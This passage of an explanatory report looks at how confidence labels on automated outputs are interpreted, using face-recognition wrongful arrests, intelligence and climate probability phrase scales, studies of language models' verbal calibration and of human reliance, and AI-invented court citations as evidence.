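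Excluding weak evidence also works less well outside court. Judges keep it from jurors partly because jurors may give it too much weight, and the side that offered it bears the loss. If a pharmacy hides every output that it can't fully validate, a patient may be harmed because the pharmacist never saw a warning that she could have checked in two minutes.

Each court case also concerns one past event, and courts rarely learn whether they were right, so they can't measure how often their verdicts are wrong. The chain makes thousands of similar decisions and can estimate its error rate by checking a sample of them. A judge who admitted the Horizon figures in 2005 had no such sample.

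## How people read and act on reliability signals

Some labels state what kind of decision an output can support. US police guidance commonly treats a face-recognition match as a lead that officers may follow up, but not as *probable cause*, the reasonable grounds they need for an arrest. Kentucky League of Cities (2025) writes in a model policy for Kentucky's police that face recognition "does not by itself establish probable cause". Police have arrested the wrong people despite labels this clear.

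### The arrest of Robert Dillon

On 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. In August 2024, deputies arrested Robert Dillon for it at his home in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. Prosecutors dropped the charges that October, and Dillon sued in June 2026. Most of what is known about the steps in between comes from his lawyers' filing, the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026). It quotes police records but gives only one side's account, and some of it is only what the lawyers believe happened.

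By that account, an officer used his phone to photograph a computer screen playing the restaurant's video. The man's face was turned away from the camera and partly in shadow. The lawyers believe a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran these photos, or others no better, through a face-recognition program. On 15 December, the sergeant emailed the investigator, who noted "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The lawyers also believe the email didn't describe the result as only a lead or mention how many other faces the search had returned.

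The investigator phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon said he had a scar from his hairline to his nose and had never been to Jacksonville Beach. In January, the restaurant's manager picked him out of six photos and wrote that she was 100% sure, although she had been busy on the night of the crime and hadn't seen or heard everything the man did. Two days later, a search of license plate readers found no trace of Dillon's two vehicles in the county around the date of the crime. The file has no entries for the next six months.

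When the investigator applied for a warrant on 31 July 2024, he quoted the 93% and reported the manager's choice. He left out the plate search, the phone call, the distance and the manager's statement that the man was a regular customer. The last omission may be the most serious, because few people are regulars at a McDonald's five hours from home. The plate search is weaker evidence, since plate readers can easily miss a car.

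### What the 93% measured

Face-recognition software turns each face into a string of numbers and scores how close two strings are. The 93% was a similarity score of this kind, not a 93% chance that Dillon was the man in the video. A search for the most similar faces always finds some, even if the culprit's photo isn't in the database.

The size of the database matters a great deal. The lawsuit puts Florida's system, which the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs, at over 38.5 million images in 2022. Suppose an innocent person's photo has only a one-in-a-million chance of scoring 93% or more against a given picture. A search of the whole database would still turn up about 38 innocent faces with that score. If the culprit is in there too and also scores 93%, a face picked at random from this group has about a 1 in 40 chance of being his. (The one in a million is made up. With blurry photos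 the real figure could be much worse.)

The manager's choice was not independent evidence, because it depended on the software's match. Suppose a witness picks the culprit from a lineup 60% of the time and picks an innocent suspect 10% of the time. Her choice then multiplies the odds of guilt by six, which raises a 1 in 40 chance of guilt to about 13%. But the software had selected Dillon because he looked like the man in the video, and the other five photos in such a lineup usually show people who look like the suspect, not the culprit. If a witness would pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, her choice multiplies the odds by only 1.2 and raises the chance of guilt to 3%.

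### A people problem

The Pinellas sheriff, a defendant in Dillon's first complaint but not the amended one, blamed the user. According to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*, his office replied that its results "are never 'matches'", that the officer was wrong to find probable cause, and that the case reflected "a people problem". The office also pointed to an agreement that required Jacksonville Beach to send officers for training before they used the system.

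The office is right that nothing in the account suggests the software malfunctioned, since it is designed to return similar faces. But the reply implies that the officer relied on the search result alone, when he also had a lineup that he may have taken for independent evidence. Another sheriff's office had also turned the result into a "93% match" before he saw it.

A similar thing happened to Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother. Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) reports that software used by police in West Fargo, North Dakota, flagged her as a "potential suspect with similar features" to a woman withdrawing money with a fake military ID. West Fargo passed this to the neighboring Fargo police as "intelligence information". A Fargo officer compared the pictures with her driver's license photo and social media accounts, and US Marshals arrested her in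 July 2025. Her bank records showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, according to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*. She got out of jail on Christmas Eve. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that she is suing for $10 million. On 2 December, Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reported that the city had asked the court to dismiss the case.

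West Fargo police had the same lead in a separate fraud case, but they told MPR News (2026) that their detectives didn't have enough evidence to charge anyone. West Fargo seems to have treated the result as a lead, while the other department treated it as nearly the whole case.

Nobody has a full count of such arrests. Yu and Wessler, two lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), listed 14 in April 2026, and the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) put the number at 15 in June. News4JAX (2026) attributes a count of "more than two dozen" since 2019 to Dillon's attorneys, which is hard to reconcile with the ACLU's count because the ACLU represents him. Fifteen is a minimum in any case. The April list leaves out Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024 over a bad check that someone else had tried to cash. None of these counts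 gives an error rate without the number of searches or of correct arrests.

### What the label lacked

Jacksonville Beach had a written order that called face-recognition results "strictly investigative leads". It's worth asking why that didn't help.

One thing it lacked was **a consequence**. Dillon's lawyers say that the department neither investigated the arrest nor retrained anyone, and that it promoted the investigator to corporal less than six weeks after prosecutors dropped the charges. The department commented only that the State Attorney's Office decides on warrants. Courts may now be starting to impose a consequence. In November 2026, a federal judge let Osorio sue the detective personally, as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated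 conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing, and the ruling only lets the case proceed. It also doesn't clearly apply to cases like Dillon's, where police also had a lineup.

The label also had no **usable number**, so readers relied on the 93% instead. A usable number would show how often the top result is the right person in searches with photos this poor, and how many other faces the search returned. The same sheriff's office passed on an "85% match" in the case of Jalil Richardson, who spent nearly three months in a Florida jail over a car theft that happened while he was at work in North Carolina. Nobody reading the two scores could have known whether the difference between them meant anything.

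The most important omission was probably a required next step. The order told officers to make their "own identity determination" but not how, and an officer could reasonably think that a lineup counted as one. Detroit and Indiana no longer let police arrest someone based only on a face-recognition lead and a photo lineup, so officers there have to find evidence that doesn't depend on the person's looks. In Dillon's case, that could have been the restaurant's payment records, which his lawyers believe nobody requested.

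Wessler (2024), in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*, argues that such warnings have failed and that cities should ban the technology. The failures are real, but they can't show how often warnings work, because an officer who reads one and drops a bad lead doesn't make the news. Still, the warnings are so common that they must have been in force for many of the wrongful arrests. The Detroit rule seems better whatever the success rate is, because a supervisor can check whether the file contains other evidence but not whether an officer heeded a warning.

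### Five forms a signal can take

The pharmacy chain faces the same design problem when it decides what to put on the pharmacist's screen.

| Signal | What she sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "90%" | A similarity score or an uncalibrated guess looks just like a probability |
| Standard phrase | "Very likely safe" | She may attach a different number to it than the chain does |
| Color or tier | A green light | The cut-off reflects someone else's penalty ratio |
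| List of permitted uses | "Adults only; check before dispensing" | It is the same for every answer, however doubtful |
| No answer | "Not available" | She never sees a warning that she could have checked |

A percentage is useful to someone who can compare it with her own threshold. If she has to act at once and the chain already knows the stakes, a color is better. Police had a percentage that wasn't a probability and a list of permitted uses with no instructions for what to do next. A calibrated percentage plus one compulsory step ("confirm the patient's age") would probably help the pharmacist more than any of the five alone.

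### Phrases with fixed meanings

Intelligence analysts tried standard phrases for likelihood long before AI developers did. In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write it, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. They had all agreed to the wording, but their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

The US intelligence agencies' directive on analytic standards, ICD 203, now ties phrases about likelihood to probability ranges. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has its own scale.

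| ICD 203 | Probability | IPCC | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

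"Very likely" has a different meaning on each of the two scales, which matters for someone with a penalty ratio of 8, whose threshold is 89%. An IPCC "very likely" is always above that threshold, but an ICD 203 "very likely" could mean 82%, when she should abstain, or 93%, when she should act.

Both bodies also separate the probability of an event from the quality of the evidence for it. ICD 203 bars analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

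Even when an organization defines its probability phrases, readers often interpret them differently. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) found that volunteers who read sentences from IPCC reports took the phrases to mean probabilities much closer to 50% than the panel intended. They usually interpreted "very likely" as well below 90%. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle and colleagues (2019) tested the ICD 203 phrases on 924 people. Without a guide, readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time. Printing the range in brackets after the phrase raised this to 66%. A clickable table of definitions or a note that appeared on mouseover didn't help much.

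Adding a few characters had a large effect. The result also suggests that an explanation one click away, where most AI companies put theirs, does little. But even when people could see the numbers, they missed the intended range a third of the time.

### How language models choose the words

A language model can also put another program's probability into words for a patient or a customer. *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, from July 2026, tested nine models on this task. The researchers gave each model 100 sampled probabilities, as if from a forecasting program. For each, the model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. The forecasts concerned floods, cancer and severe drug reactions (high stakes), gambling (medium), and restaurants and trips to see the northern lights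 (low).

Each model's score runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether the model used stronger phrases for higher numbers, with a deduction for phrases it never used.

| Model | Likelihood phrases |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.70 |

The other six did worse. GPT-5.4 also chose the same phrase every time it saw the same numbers, and its wording was on average only 8 percentage points off the values experts attach to those phrases. For most of the other models, the gap was 24 to 41 points. All nine tended to overstate how likely things were. Giving the models the correct summary figures instead of the raw samples didn't help, so the difficulty seems to be in choosing words rather than in the arithmetic.

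The stakes had no consistent effect, though six topics are too few to rule out a modest one. Some models' scores changed from one topic to another, but not in line with how serious the topic was, and GPT-5.4's scores hardly changed. This is good for this task, because "very likely" should mean the same thing for a tumor as for a good dinner. A model that used "likely" instead of "unlikely" because cancer is frightening would be setting λ for the patient without her knowledge.

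No model scored above 0.40 on the certainty phrases, and all of them kept to the middle of the scale with phrases like "somewhat certain". The models did better than these scores suggest. Even the least certain forecasts in the test had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so a model that never said "completely uncertain" was arguably right. When the researchers scored the phrases against the actual spread of the samples, GPT-5.4 rose from 0.37 to 0.57. That is still mediocre, and too low for a reader to rely on a model's own words for how solid a forecast is.

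### Whether stated uncertainty improves decisions

Accurate statements of confidence are useful only if they change what people do. In an early study, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had people guess incomes with a model's help. Showing people the model's confidence led them to rely on the model more when it was confident and less when it wasn't, but their final answers were no more accurate. If people struggle with the same cases as the model, knowing that it is unsure doesn't give them a better answer.

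In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine wrote "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its mistakes, though they still accepted some. The impersonal version, "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant, so whether a hedge works may depend on small differences in wording.

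Moderate hedging can work better than heavy hedging. Xu, Song and Lee (2025), in *Confronting verbalized uncertainty*, had 156 people play a word-guessing game with an AI partner whose tone was confident, moderately unsure or very unsure. People did best, and trusted the partner most, when its tone was moderately unsure. However, the study had six groups of only about 26 people each, and nothing was at stake in the game.

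In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked participants to read models' answers and judge how likely they were to be right. When the models said nothing special about their confidence, participants overestimated their accuracy, and longer explanations made participants more confident even though the longer answers were no more accurate. When the researchers rewrote the explanations so that the tone matched the model's internal confidence, participants got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants only judged the answers and didn't have to act on them.

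The results are fairly consistent with each other if what matters is which answers the model hedges. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, to someone with a penalty ratio of 8.

| Hedging | Right answers she accepts | Wrong answers she accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| The same on every answer | 63 | 7 | 7 |
| Mostly on the wrong answers | 81 | 5 | 41 |

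Putting the same hedge on every answer makes readers more cautious and slightly worse off, but a hedge that tracks the model's errors helps them a lot, even if they ignore it half the time. The same sentence can therefore help or harm, depending on how well the model distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. An experiment in which the researchers decide which answers get hedges can't show what effect a real model's hedges would have.

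In *From Calibration to Collaboration*, Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) review 40 methods for estimating language models' uncertainty. They object that researchers mostly test the methods on benchmarks that don't resemble real use, consider only the uncertainty from gaps in the model's knowledge, and optimize scores that may not reflect any benefit to users. They want researchers to test the methods with people making decisions.

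A claim that a confidence display makes decisions safer needs evidence of how people use it. The face-recognition cases support this. Improving the software's scores would not have helped Dillon much, because the trouble came from how two police agencies interpreted a score. The practical objection is that a calibration score takes minutes to compute, while a study with 400 people takes weeks, by which time the model may be out of date. Developers will reasonably go on using calibration and AUROC to choose between methods. The few experiments above mostly used volunteers who lost nothing by being wrong, so they are weak evidence of how a pharmacist would act at the end of a long shift.

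Signals other than confidence can also affect how much people rely on AI answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) report an experiment with 308 people. Adding explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers, while adding sources made them rely less on the wrong ones.

### When the label falls off

A reliability signal can help only if it reaches the person who decides. Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail after police in Maryland, a state she had never visited, sought her for bank fraud in three counties. According to Yu and Wessler, someone on an email list for investigators ran the suspect's picture through face-recognition software and sent back her name. The bank's investigator told the first county that she had been identified "using facial recognition software". He told the other two that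 the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, who was already a suspect in the first county's case. This left out the software and made the first county's mistake look like evidence.

Lawyers, too, pass on AI output without labeling it. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a California insurance case, one lawyer used AI tools to write an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm. They put its contents into a brief without knowing where they came from. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited decisions didn't exist. The special master, a retired judge handling the dispute, wrote that he had found the citations persuasive until he tried to look them up. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

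Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material in court filings. It had passed 500 cases by the end of 2025 and has grown since. It includes only cases where a court noticed the invented material and wrote about it, so the number of filings with invented citations must be higher. Most chatbots display a warning to check important facts, but the warning isn't included when someone copies the text.

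Developers can't make people copy a warning, but they can supply information that stays useful without one, such as a link to the cited court decision. Anyone who receives a citation can look it up in a few minutes, as the special master did, whether or not they know that AI wrote it. The judge who received the "93% match" had nothing to look up. Checking it would have required the original photo, the other faces that the search returned, and some record of how often such matches are wrong.
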